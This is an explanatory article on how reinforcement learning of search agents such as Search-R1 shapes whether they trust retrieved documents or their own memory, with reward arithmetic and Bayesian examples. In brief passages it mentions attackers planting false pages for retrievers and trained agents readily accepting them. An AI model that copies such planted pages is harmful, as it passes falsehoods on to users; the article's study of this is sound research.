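# When Retrieved Documents Contradict What a Search Agent Remembers: The Effect of Reinforcement Learning

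## Search agents, their training, and disagreement between memory and documents

A search agent is a language model that decides when to query a search engine, what to search for, and when to stop reading and answer. Developers usually start from a pretrained model and train it by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many questions, a program scores the answers, and an optimiser adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The trained agent can draw an answer from its own weights or from the pages it fetches, and sometimes the two disagree. It might then copy the page, keep its own answer, or judge which has better support. It is hard to predict which of these habits training will instil, because the standard training material seems to contain few such disagreements.

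### Memory, retrieval and the search loop

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, and a model that does this well stores many facts in its weights. Researchers call these facts parametric memory, with the working definition being whatever the model can state without being given any documents. The model's context is the text it is given, including retrieved passages.

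In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured parametric memory by asking each model questions "closed-book", without any evidence, and having it write out the background to its answer. They kept the wrong answers, since mistaken beliefs are also stored in the weights. Then they gave each model its own background text as evidence and asked again. On PopQA, a set of questions about named entities, the eight models changed their answers between 2.3% and 16.6% of the time. This suggests that a remembered answer can be unstable, and the researchers dropped the questions where the answer changed.

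The simplest way to add documents is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software runs one search on the question and gives the passages it finds to the model, which answers once. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search*, trace the move from this method to search agents, which search repeatedly and rewrite their queries based on the results. Repeated searching helps with questions that take more than one step. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, give the example of a question about the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the release of the album "Apple". A reader has to find out that this was Andrew Wood before looking up his earlier band, Malfunkshun, and a single search on the original wording may well return only the first of the two pages needed.

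### The Search-R1 recipe

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) published the training recipe that has become the standard example in *Search-R1*. They started from Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards but open, so other groups could repeat and alter the procedure. *Agentic-R* (2026) follows the same training approach, and *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) uses the same protocol to test seven released agents.

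The training questions come from two collections. Natural Questions consists of real Google queries for which annotators marked the answer in a Wikipedia article, and *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020) lists 79,168 of them for training. HotpotQA adds about 90,000 questions, which crowd workers wrote for Yang and colleagues while looking at Wikipedia paragraphs. The documents also come from Wikipedia, so they share a source with the expected answers. *Dense Passage Retrieval* took the English edition of 20 December 2018, removed tables and infoboxes, and split the rest into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words each. These passages stay the same throughout training, even if the facts they describe change.

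In each run, the model receives the question with a short instruction to reason first, to search if it lacks knowledge, and to answer once it needs nothing more. It writes its reasoning and then a query between two markers. The software detects the markers, pauses the model, and sends the query to a retriever called E5, which represents queries and passages as vectors and returns the three passages closest to the query. The software adds these passages to the text, and the model continues from there. The cycle repeats until the model writes an answer or has taken four actions. The instruction does not tell the model what to do when a passage looks wrong.

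One of the paper's case studies illustrates the loop with a question about the city and state where the singer behind a women's fragrance called "Curious" was born. The agent searched for the fragrance and found a passage naming Britney Spears, searched for her birthplace and found McComb, Mississippi, ran a third search on the town, and answered correctly. The same base model, trained with reinforcement learning but without a search engine, wrongly identified the singer as Beyoncé and answered Houston.

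Jin and colleagues scored each run by exact match, giving 1 if the answer string equalled the reference after minor normalisation and 0 otherwise. They gave no marks for format, good queries or sound reasoning. A score that depends only on the final answer is called an outcome reward. Under this reward, a correct answer scores 1 whether the agent copied it from the three retrieved passages or disregarded them and recalled it from memory. An agent that admits it does not know the answer scores 0, the same as for a wrong guess.

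The text of a finished run mixes tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model wrote with passages that the retriever inserted. By default, training would treat all of it as the model's output and make the model more or less likely to produce the passages themselves. Jin and colleagues therefore exclude retrieved tokens from the loss, the quantity that the optimiser minimises. The 7-billion-parameter base model averaged 0.431 exact match over seven test sets with this exclusion and 0.343 without it. The exclusion also means that training changes what the model writes before and after a passage without directly teaching it the contents of Wikipedia. Some facts could still reach the model's memory, though, because the final answer is among the trained tokens.

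For comparison, a model of the same size scored 0.181 when it answered directly from memory, 0.276 after reinforcement learning without search, and 0.304 with a single round of retrieval. Retrieval improved scores on these questions, but the trained agent's average fell to 0.400 with five passages per search instead of three. Jin and colleagues suspect that the extra, often irrelevant passages discouraged the model from using what it retrieved. They did not test that explanation, but if it is correct, the quality of the training corpus already affects how much an agent relies on what it retrieves.

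### How a score changes the model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and in reinforcement learning these probabilities are its policy. Policy-gradient methods sample complete runs from the policy, score them, and adjust the weights to make tokens more probable if their run scored better than expected and less probable if it scored worse. A run's advantage is its score minus the expected score.

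Methods differ in where the expectation comes from. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the default in Search-R1, trains a second network, the critic, to predict the score. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without the critic. The model attempts the same question several times, and the group's average score serves as the expectation. If attempt *i* scores rᵢ, its advantage is

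Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

and every token the model wrote in that attempt receives the same Aᵢ.

The GRPO version of Search-R1 uses five attempts per question. If two of the five correctly answer McComb, the mean score is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so each successful run gets an advantage of about +1.22 and each failed one about −0.82. If only one run succeeds, it gets +2 and the others get −0.5, so rare successes get more weight. If all five succeed or all five fail, every advantage is zero, and the group affects training only through a small penalty that keeps the model near its starting point. Lin and colleagues describe a variant called DAPO that discards such questions and samples replacements.

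In Search-R1, GRPO learned faster than PPO but sometimes collapsed late in training, and the two reached similar training rewards. For conflicts between memory and documents, the choice between them probably matters less than the fact that both learn from differences in reward. When memory and the retrieved page give the same right answer, a run that copied the page and a run that ignored it both receive a reward of 1, so training favours neither habit. The two habits receive different rewards only when memory and the page disagree.

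### Two kinds of conflict, and a missing answer

*Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) defines terms that later work such as *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) still uses. A context-memory conflict occurs when a retrieved passage supports a different answer from the one the model gives without documents. An inter-document conflict, which the paper calls "inter-context", occurs when two retrieved passages support different answers, regardless of what the model remembers. An intra-memory conflict occurs when a model gives different answers to rewordings of the same question. This complicates experiments, because researchers need a stable remembered answer before they can contradict it.

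Whether a passage creates a context-memory conflict depends on the model reading it. The passage placing Spears's birth in McComb conflicts with the memory of a model that answers Houston, but not with that of a model that already answers McComb. An inter-document conflict depends only on the pages. An agent that reads three passages at a time can meet both kinds of conflict at once, for instance when two passages disagree and the remembered answer matches one of them. An experiment that plants a false page beside a true one can therefore measure a mixture of the two conflicts' effects.

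A passage can also lack the answer. The third search in the fragrance run returned a passage that gave McComb's population and founding date but didn't mention any singer. If that had been the only passage, the agent could have answered from memory, searched again or abstained (declined to answer). Answering from memory would not have meant that it was ignoring contrary evidence. *Sufficient Context* (2024) sorts questions by whether the passages contain enough to answer them. Models with insufficient passages still answered a large portion of the questions correctly, but they often invented an answer when they should have abstained.

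These distinctions are harder to apply to questions with several steps. The first passage in the fragrance run gave no birthplace, so it could not contradict the answer "Houston", but it did contradict the assumption behind that answer, that the singer was Beyoncé. A researcher who checks passages only against the model's final answer would miss this conflict.

### Four cases, and why one rate cannot summarise them

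The agent's memory can be right or wrong, and so can the document, which gives four combinations. The fragrance question can illustrate all four if we invent a false page that gives New Orleans as the birthplace.

| Answer in memory | Answer on the page | Best response | Characteristic failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| McComb (right) | McComb (right) | McComb | None: the sources agree |
| Houston (wrong) | McComb (right) | McComb, from the page | Prior override: the agent answers Houston |
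| McComb (right) | New Orleans (wrong) | McComb, from memory | Over-deference: the agent answers New Orleans |
| Houston (wrong) | New Orleans (wrong) | Search again or abstain | Either available answer is wrong |

Over-deference means adopting a document's wrong answer despite remembering the right one. Prior override means keeping a wrong remembered answer even though a retrieved document gave the right one. Case-by-case weighing has no row of its own because it is a pattern across rows. For example, the agent switches from Houston to McComb when a document gives McComb, but keeps McComb when a document gives New Orleans.

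The agent has to do this without knowing which row it is in, and the wording of the page may be little help. Xie and colleagues had ChatGPT write passages contradicting each model's memory, and both true and false ones read smoothly. One passage names Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France, contradicting a model that correctly remembered Paris. Another correctly names Otto Preminger as producer of the film *The Cardinal*, which a model had attributed to Martin Ransohoff. An agent therefore has to rely on its confidence in its own answer and any signs of reliability on the page.

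Experimenters often summarise behaviour as the share of cases in which the model gives the document's answer, or as the complement of that share. Suppose one agent weighs its sources well, answering McComb in the first three rows of the table and abstaining in the last, while a second answers McComb, Houston, New Orleans and Houston. Both give the page's answer in two of the four rows, a context-following rate of 50%, even though the first agent is never wrong and the second is right only in the first row, where its memory and the page agree.

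The general reason takes two lines of algebra. Set aside the cases where both sources are wrong, and let *q* be the share of conflicts in which the page is right. Let *a* be the rate at which the agent follows right pages and *b* the rate at which it follows wrong ones, and suppose it always gives one of the two answers. Then

following rate = q·a + (1 − q)·b

accuracy = q·a + (1 − q)·(1 − b)

When an agent follows wrong pages, its copying rate rises and its accuracy falls. The share of pages that are right, *q*, is set by the test and not by the agent. The copying rate determines accuracy only when *q* is 1 or 0. An agent that always copies scores perfectly when every page is right and zero when every page is wrong.

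Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, also point out that a model can pass a test built only from wrong documents by ignoring every document. They included both accurate and wrong documents and split the results by whether the document or the model's memory was right. When only the document was right, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, two leading models of that year, each gave the document's answer about 90% of the time, so a test with only accurate documents would have rated them about equal. But when only memory was right, GPT-4o gave the document's answer 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%.

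### Why memory and documents disagree

Xu and colleagues trace context-memory conflicts to two causes. A model's memory can be out of date because its weights stop changing when training ends, in which case the model should trust the newer page. Or the page can contain misinformation, in which case memory may be more reliable. They therefore consider it undesirable for a model to trust either source blindly.

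A model's memory and a retrieved page can disagree for several reasons. Pretraining text contains errors, and models absorb some of them. Pages can also be out of date, mistaken or written as jokes. Wu and colleagues recall Google's AI summaries advising people to put glue on pizza, presumably because of an erroneous or satirical page. An attacker can also write false pages and place them where a retriever will find them. *ConflictBank* (2024) adds words with several meanings, where memory and page may both be right about different things.

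The standard training set-up contains an unusual selection from this list. Its corpus is Wikipedia as of December 2018, while Qwen2.5 came out in 2024, so the model's memory is probably more current on any fact that changed in between. For example, a query about who leads the British government would return pages about Theresa May. The answer key is about as old as the corpus, so training rewards answers that agree with Wikipedia from around 2018, and an up-to-date answer to this question would score 0.

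The frozen corpus used in training contains almost no planted falsehoods. Yang and colleagues observe in *EchoSpec* that repetition of a claim and evidence for it always go together in clean corpora, and the trained agents they tested often accepted claims from false pages once these were added to the collection. A passage in the frozen corpus that addresses a training question should usually agree with the answer key, since both come from the same encyclopedia. In most conflicts during training, therefore, the agent's memory is wrong by the key and the page is right, so copying the page is rewarded.

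## How often memory and documents disagree during training

No published study appears to have logged the remembered answer, the retrieved passages and the reference answer for every question in a training run, which would be the ideal way to find out whether conflicts are rare. The available figures come from test sets and ordinary web searches. They suggest that training often includes questions where the model remembers a wrong answer and the retrieved page is correct, but seldom ones where the model remembers the right answer and the page contradicts it.

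### How much the agent already knows

*AdaSearch* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how many questions a search agent could have answered without searching. They ran the released 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 agent on seven question sets, then asked it the same questions but told it to use only its own knowledge. On average, it got 39.4% right with search and 27.6% right from memory.

Search-R1 nevertheless searched on every question. Lin, Chen and colleagues grade search decisions with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall in identifying questions that need no search. Search-R1 identified none, so it scored 0. This matters for counting conflicts because an agent that always searches cannot avoid pages that contradict its memory. Jin and colleagues also found that their agent searched more often as training went on.

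Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Search Wisely*, made a similar count for individual searches on four sets of multi-step questions. They asked each agent to answer its own search queries without searching. Search-R1 could do so for 27.7% of its search steps, and R1-Searcher, another open agent trained by reinforcement learning, for 20.2%. The agents could still see the preceding text, including any passages from earlier searches, so the share they knew from memory alone is probably lower.

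A page can contradict a correct memory only if the agent has one. Based on these over-search rates, that can happen in at most about 28% of Search-R1's search steps on these test sets. Wu, Zhang and colleagues did not measure how many of those steps returned a contradicting page.

How much a model seems to remember depends on how researchers test it. In Jin and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-7B answered 13.4% of Natural Questions correctly when prompted directly, 4.8% when prompted to reason step by step, and 29.7% after reinforcement learning without search. Formatting probably explains part of the spread, since exact-match scoring counts a right answer as wrong if it is in the wrong form. The 29.7% figure is probably the fairest estimate of what the model remembers, although the training may also have taught it some new facts.

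### What accuracy with and without search implies

Suppose memory is right on a share *a* of questions and retrieval returns the reference answer on a share *r*. These two numbers don't reveal how often memory is right while retrieval lacks the answer, but they do limit it:

max(0, a − r) ≤ share ≤ min(a, 1 − r)

The share is smallest when memory and retrieval succeed on as many of the same questions as possible, and largest when they overlap as little as possible. The same reasoning gives upper and lower limits for the other three combinations.

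Published results for these agents usually give accuracy with search instead of *r*, so the table below uses that accuracy to estimate *r*. It can be lower than *r* because an agent may misread a page that contains the answer, or higher because an agent may answer from memory when no page helped. The first two columns use results from Jin and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter models, and the third uses Lin, Chen and colleagues' averages.

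| | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | Seven-set average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without search | 29.7% | 24.2% | 27.6% |
| Right with search | 48.0% | 43.3% | 39.4% |
| Right both ways | 0–29.7% | 0–24.2% | 0–27.6% |
| Wrong from memory, right with search | 18.3–48.0% | 19.1–43.3% | 11.8–39.4% |
| Right from memory, wrong with search | 0–29.7% | 0–24.2% | 0–27.6% |
| Wrong both ways | 22.3–52.0% | 32.5–56.7% | 33.0–60.6% |

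The limits on "right from memory, wrong with search" are useless here because they run from zero to the full share of questions the model answers correctly from memory. On Natural Questions, the upper limit would start to fall only if *r* exceeded 70.3%.

The limits on "wrong from memory, right with search" are more informative. For at least 18% of the questions in each of the two training collections, the model answers incorrectly from memory but gives the reference answer after searching. Most of these cases should be context-memory conflicts, so conflicts in general are not rare. The 18% figure is approximate, because the first two columns compare two separately trained models and some answers counted as wrong may only be badly formatted.

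### Counts from live web search

Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024) counted conflicts directly in *Astute RAG*. They sampled about 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA (trivia), BioASQ (biomedicine) and PopQA, and retrieved ten passages for each with Google Search. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered every question with and without the passages. They counted a conflict when exactly one of the two answers was correct, which happened on 19.2% of questions. The answer from memory was correct in 47.4% of the conflicts, and the answer given with the passages was correct in 52.6%.

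After reading the passages, Claude lost a right answer on 9.1% of all questions and gained one on 10.1%, so its overall accuracy rose from 54.5% to 55.5%. Given those two accuracies, the share of lost answers could have been anywhere from 0 to 44.5%, and it would have been about 24% if success from memory and success with retrieval were independent. The actual share was much lower because questions that are easy from memory tend to be easy with search too.

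Claude kept about five-sixths of the answers it knew. If the same held for Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions, memory would be right and search wrong on about 5% of questions. This is a rough guess because the model and the corpus both differ.

Even that 5% would not all be contradiction, since some passages, like the one on McComb's population, just lack the answer. Wang and colleagues found that conflicts were most frequent when only about 10% of the passages contained the correct answer, and much less frequent when none did. They infer that when a search finds no correct answer, it tends to return irrelevant passages rather than false ones.

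Their definition also misses some conflicts and includes some cases that aren't conflicts. If a page contradicts Claude and Claude correctly ignores it, both answers are right and the case doesn't count. If ten irrelevant passages confuse Claude into a wrong answer, the case counts even though no page contradicted what Claude remembered.

When memory and documents conflict, how often each is right depends on how much the model knows. On the Natural Questions part of the sample, retrieval lowered Claude's accuracy from 47.1% to 44.4%, so it lost a right answer on at least 2.7% of these questions. The same passages raised the accuracy of Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, from 29.8% to 39.3%. Without retrieval, Nemo scores almost the same as Qwen2.5-7B in the table, so its result is probably a better guide to the standard recipe than Claude's. Training that starts from a stronger model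 should produce more cases in which the model correctly remembers an answer that the document gets wrong.

Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, measured how often web pages disagree with each other. They took questions that earlier annotators had labelled unambiguous, retrieved up to ten Google results for each, and asked crowd workers which answers the results supported. For 25% of the questions, the results supported more than one answer.

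That figure counts conflicts between documents, but it also implies conflicts with memory. When two pages support different answers, a model's remembered answer can match at most one of them, so at least one page contradicts it. For about a quarter of such questions, a search of the live web would therefore return at least one page that contradicts the model's memory, whatever it remembers. The true share may be somewhat lower, because Liu and colleagues counted any difference between answers, even if the pages did not strictly contradict each other. A frozen copy of Wikipedia that returns three passages per search should produce fewer such cases, but there seems to be no equivalent count.

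### Old pages and old answer keys

In some conflicts the page and the answer key agree but are both out of date, as with the question about the British government. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Natural Questions, which asks which city will host the next Winter Olympics. The reference answer is Beijing, but by 2025 the right answer was Milan. If a model remembers Milan and retrieves a 2018 page naming Beijing, the memory counts as wrong in training and the page as right.

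Many questions have answers that could change. Zhang and Choi (2021) estimated in *SituatedQA* that the answers to about 16.5% of Natural Questions depend on when or where someone asks them. Pletenev and colleagues ran a classifier on samples of 500 questions and found that the answers could change for 18% of Natural Questions, 10% of HotpotQA and 6% of TriviaQA.

Far fewer answers have changed. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) classed 10.19% of 7,830 questions from Natural Questions as time-sensitive and searched the web for current answers in July 2025. The reference answer was outdated for 24.19% of the time-sensitive questions, or about 2.5% of all 7,830. At that rate, about 1,950 of the 79,168 training questions would have outdated answers.

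A stale reference answer penalises a correct memory only if the model remembers the newer fact. Jiang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the current answer and failed to match the reference on 12.41% of the time-sensitive questions, or about 1.3% of all questions. The 12.41% figure is probably too high. The model gave the current answer to only 18.30% of the time-sensitive questions in total, so if both percentages were accurate, it would have been right on about half of the questions whose answers had changed but only about 8% of those whose answers had not, which is hard to believe. A language model judged whether answers matched, and inconsistent judgements may have inflated the figure.

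*Generate rather than Retrieve* (2022), a paper on having models write their own background passages, gives a much higher estimate: 13 of 100 examples from Natural Questions had a problem with dates. One example asks about baseball's National League most valuable player. The reference answer is Giancarlo Stanton, the 2017 winner, and the model answered Christian Yelich, the 2018 winner. The sample is small, and the count includes questions like this one, whose answer changes every year. Yelich won in November 2018, a month before the date of the standard Wikipedia copy, so even that frozen copy may contradict the reference answer.

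Old passages can also lead a model to answer against what it knows. Jiang and colleagues tested this on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions that come with supporting passages. Without the passages, the share of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers that matched present-day facts was 2.67 points higher than the share that matched the reference answers. With the passages, it was 12.22 points lower.

Replacing the corpus with a newer one would not solve the problem if the answer key stayed the same, because the agent would sometimes lose reward for copying a correct answer from a new page. *Generate rather than Retrieve* cites a finding that switching from the December 2018 Wikipedia to the December 2021 edition lowers exact match on Natural Questions by 4.4 points. Newer documents also did not fully update the answers of a retrieval system trained on the old ones. When Zhang and Choi gave such a system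 a Wikipedia copy from February 2021, it was about 15 points less accurate on questions whose answers had changed than on those whose answers had not.

### Common, scarce and uncounted cases

Of the four combinations of memory and page, a wrong memory with a right page is clearly common, occurring in at least 18% of the questions in each training collection. Cases where memory and page agree on the right answer are probably common too. If Qwen2.5-7B keeps five-sixths of what it knows, as Claude did, these cases would make up about a quarter of Natural Questions.

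Cases where the model remembers the right answer but a retrieved page contradicts it seem to be rare during training. The rough estimate of 5% for Natural Questions also includes cases where the pages merely lack the answer, and nobody seems to have separated the two on the frozen corpus. Questions with outdated reference answers don't add to the total, because the reward counts the current answer as wrong.

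The case where memory and documents are both wrong is the least understood. In the table, the agent is wrong both with and without search on at least 22% of Natural Questions and 32% of HotpotQA. Some of the pages retrieved for these questions contradict the model's wrong answer with another wrong answer, some don't address the question, and some contain the right answer in a form that exact match rejects. Accuracy figures don't separate these cases, and they can also miss changes in the agent's answers. In *Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026), an agent consistently changed the meaning of its answer on 40 of 400 questions from Natural Questions when the document collection changed, but on 35 of those 40, exact match scored every answer 0 both before and after the change.

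Developers can also change these proportions by choosing different questions. For their own training runs, Lin, Chen and colleagues had the starting model attempt each question ten times without search. They selected 4,096 questions that it got right at least half the time and 4,096 that it got right less often. The model's memory is right much more often on such a set than on the standard mixture, so retrieved pages can contradict a correct memory more often, provided the corpus contains pages that are wrong.

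## What a reward for correct answers teaches when conflicts are rare

If pages rarely contradict a correct memory during training, an agent can earn almost all of the available reward without learning to doubt a page. Simple arithmetic, starting from what an ideal agent would do, gives a rough idea of how much reward the agent misses and how likely training is to correct its habit of trusting pages.

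### How much a contradicting page should count

Suppose an agent remembers answer A and retrieves a passage that gives answer B. By Bayes' rule,

P(B | passage) / P(A | passage) = [P(B) / P(A)] × [P(passage | B) / P(passage | A)]

The first ratio on the right is the prior odds, meaning how probable B was compared with A before the agent read anything. The second ratio is how much more likely the passage is if B is true than if A is true.

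In an invented example, the singer behind "Curious" could have been born in any of six cities. The agent gives McComb (A) a probability of 0.9 and each of the other five, including New Orleans (B), 0.02. The corpus names the true city with probability *r* and otherwise names one of the five wrong cities, each equally likely. The agent therefore retrieves a passage naming New Orleans with probability *r* if the singer was born there and (1 − *r*)/5 if the singer was born in McComb, so the second ratio is 5*r*/(1 − *r*).

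If the corpus is right 95% of the time, that ratio is 95. Multiplying it by the prior odds of 0.02/0.9 gives odds of 2.1 to 1, so New Orleans has about a 68% chance of being correct if McComb is the only alternative. If the corpus is right 70% of the time, the ratio is only 11.7, and the chance falls to about 21%. The agent should change its answer with the first corpus and keep it with the second, even though its memory and the passage are the same in both cases.

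The two answers are equally likely when the corpus is right 90% of the time, which is also the agent's confidence in McComb. When all the wrong answers are equally likely, their number cancels out, and the agent should accept the page's answer whenever the corpus is more reliable than the agent's memory. An agent only 60% sure of McComb should accept New Orleans from either corpus.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) gives a more general form of the rule, in which a source's errors need not be spread evenly. A passage is weaker evidence for an answer if wrong pages often give that answer. If half of the wrong pages in the 95% corpus named New Orleans, the ratio would fall from 95 to 38, and McComb would be slightly more likely. A second independent passage from the 70% corpus would raise the probability of New Orleans from 21% to 75%, but a second passage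 copied from the first should not change it.

All of this requires an assumption about how reliable the source is. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) points out that simply accepting a statement as true means assuming its source has a reliability of one, so no later evidence could change the reader's mind.

### Measuring how far a page moves a model

Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, proposed two ways to measure the influence of a context. The persuasion score of a passage compares the model's probabilities for every answer with and without the passage:

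persuasion = Σ P(answer | passage, question) × log [P(answer | passage, question) / P(answer | question)]

A passage's persuasion score is zero if the passage doesn't change the model's answer probabilities, and the score grows as they change more. The susceptibility score of a question about a person, place or thing is the average persuasion score of many passages, so it estimates how easily text can change those probabilities.

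In the six-city illustration, the ideal agent's persuasion score is about 1.95 in the 95% corpus and 0.28 in the 70% corpus. An agent that simply copies New Orleans scores 3.91 in both. A low score can therefore reflect good judgement or stubbornness, and a high score can reflect a justified correction or gullibility. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) later measured movement toward a chosen target answer. This adds a direction, but the measure still doesn't depend on whether the target is true.

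Du and colleagues' results suggest that models have some of the information they need to weigh memory against a document. They tested Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters on 122 kinds of question, using both real and invented names. When questions were open-ended, the 6.9-billion-parameter model's answers were significantly less susceptible to context for real names than for invented ones on 73 of the 122 kinds. Susceptibility also tended to be lower when a name and its answer had appeared together more often in the pretraining text, though the correlation was weak (−0.23).

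Other measurements suggest that models give their memory too little weight. Kawada and Kellis estimated the weight a model keeps on its initial preference between two answers after it receives a new answer from outside. A Bayesian reader would keep the full preference, a weight of 1. On arithmetic problems, nine models had weights between 0.20 and 0.65, and each model's weight was lower when the answer came from a tool than when it came from a user.

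If the agent in the 70% corpus gave its memory a weight of 0.4 and did everything else correctly, its prior odds in favour of McComb would shrink from 45 to 1 to about 4.6 to 1, and the probability it assigns to New Orleans would rise from 21% to 72%. The experiments used calculators, not search engines, but if agents discount their memory in the same way when they read retrieved pages, many will start training with a tendency to copy those pages.

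### What each habit earns

Suppose a training set has 1,000 questions, each with one retrieved page. The agent gets one point for a correct answer and none otherwise.

| What is right | Questions | Always copy | Always use memory | Weigh perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and page | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Page only | 500 | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Memory only | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Neither | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
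| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 440 | 940 |

The 40 questions in the third row are consistent with the rough estimate of 5% for Natural Questions. The 60 in the last row are fewer than real training sets seem to contain. Abstaining on those 60 gets no reward, as in Search-R1, and the reward would have to subtract points for wrong answers to encourage it.

An agent that learns to copy the retrieved documents instead of answering from memory gains 460 points, which is 92% of the possible improvement. Learning to weigh the documents against its memory perfectly would add only 40 more.

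Imperfect weighing can even score worse than copying. Suppose an agent correctly resists the page on a share *s* of the 40 questions and wrongly resists it on a share *e* of the 500. Its score is

900 + 40*s* − 500*e*

Of the 540 conflicts where one source is right, the page is right in 500 (93%) and the agent's memory in 40. An agent that can't tell which source is right therefore earns the most reward by always copying the page. Even an agent that gets all 40 right earns less than one that always copies if it also rejects more than 8% of the correct pages. For an agent that gets half of the 40 right, the limit is 4%.

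Weighing still earns the most reward, and with unlimited training even a small advantage should be enough for the agent to learn it. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard result about training with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If an answer earns an extra reward *R* and the penalty has weight β, the best possible policy raises the log-odds of that answer (the natural logarithm of its odds) by *R*/β. Jin and colleagues set β to 0.001 in Search-R1. With that weight, an advantage of just 0.01 in average reward would raise the log-odds by 10, multiplying the odds by about 22,000. The penalty would hardly hold the agent back, but a real training run may not get close to the best policy.

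### How seldom an attempt shows that resistance pays

Reinforcement learning can only reward responses that the agent tries. Suppose that when a page contradicts its memory, the agent gives the page's answer in 98% of attempts and its remembered answer in the other 2%. That split is a plausible starting point, at least for strong models. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) gave models a single sentence that contradicted what they knew. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time, and GPT-5.5 followed it 98.4% of the time.

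With GRPO, an agent learns nothing from a group of attempts that all score the same. *Stable-MM-R1* (2026) gives the probability of such a group as *p*ᴳ + (1 − *p*)ᴳ, where *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *G* is the number of attempts. On the 40 questions where only memory is right, *p* is 0.02, so with five attempts per question, only about 10% of groups include an attempt that rejects the page's answer. About 4 groups in every 1,000 can therefore teach the agent to reject a wrong page.

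The agent will also resist correct pages. If it does so in 2% of attempts on the 500 questions where only the page is right, about 48 groups will contain an attempt that loses its reward by resisting. A lone failure gets an advantage of −2, the same size as the +2 for a lone success, but training punishes resistance about 12 times as often as it rewards it. Training should therefore make resistance rarer still, unless the agent can tell the two kinds of question apart.

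A signal of 0.4% may still be large enough to learn from. Search-R1 trains for 500 steps with a batch size of 512. If the batch size counts questions, that makes 256,000 groups, and about 1,000 of them would reward resistance if the rate stayed at 0.4%. However, the 12-to-1 imbalance would probably drive the rate down. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to problems in this kind of training, also warns that the share of questions with mixed results shrinks as a model improves.

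What the agent learns depends heavily on when it is most likely to reject the page. Suppose it does so in 10% of attempts on the 40 questions where memory is right, but in only 0.5% on the 500 where memory is wrong. About 16 groups per 1,000 would reward resistance and about 12 would punish it. An agent with a good sense of what it knows could therefore learn to weigh its sources from the same questions that teach another agent to copy the page. It could use a signal like the lower susceptibility that Du and colleagues found for familiar names.

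Larger groups would catch more of these rare attempts. With 16 attempts per question instead of five, about 28% of groups on the 40 questions would include one that resists. But Jin and colleagues compared group sizes of one, three and five, and found that models trained with larger groups learned faster but tended to do worse afterwards. Average accuracy over the seven test sets was 0.410 with one attempt per question and 0.350 with five. *F-GRPO* (2026) is a variant of GRPO designed to stop models from forgetting rare solutions. After training with eight attempts per question, models trained with *F-GRPO* gave rare correct solutions a higher total probability than models trained with ordinary GRPO did on 89 of 97 problems.

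PPO, Search-R1's default method, has a similar problem. In *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023), Razin, Zhou and colleagues proved that under PPO and simpler policy-gradient methods, the expected update from a question shrinks toward zero as the standard deviation of its reward does, even if the average reward is low. On a question where 98% of attempts copy a false page, the standard deviation is 0.14, compared with 0.5 if half do. Razin and colleagues expect this problem particularly when training tries to reverse something a model already does.

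They also found that it helps to train the model on some correct answers first, because this supervised training does not depend on the model producing the right answer by chance. On some datasets, supervised training on 1% of the questions was enough for later reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it reached after supervised training on all of them. They used GPT-2 and T5, which are much older models, and did not study conflicts with documents, but a few examples in which the model is right to resist a document might help a search agent in the same way.

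### How a memory-first habit could survive

The same lack of signal could instead preserve an agent's reliance on memory. On the 400 questions where memory and page agree, an agent that reads the page receives the same reward as one that decides on its answer first and searches only to confirm it (prior-driven reasoning). *ExTra* (2026) shows formally that only the penalty for moving away from the starting model then has any effect. That penalty tends to preserve the agent's original habits.

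The fragrance question from Search-R1 shows how hard it is to tell whether an agent searches to confirm an answer it remembers or to learn the answer from documents. The agent had already found McComb when it ran its third search, which Jin and colleagues describe as self-verification. It was checking something it had read, but a search to check a remembered answer would have earned the same reward. An agent that stops searching once one page supports its answer will also miss any later pages that contradict it.

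Training on the invented set would soon break an agent's habit of always using memory, because that habit would lose 500 points on questions that only the page gets right. But a stronger model would know more of the answers. Suppose that memory and page are both right on 850 questions, only the page on 50, only memory on 40, and neither on 60. Copying still scores 900 and perfect weighing 940, but relying on memory now scores 890. If the agent starts by using memory in 98% of attempts, training rewards it for following a page in about 5 groups per 1,000 and penalizes it for doing so in about 4. Training would then do little to change whichever habit the agent began with.

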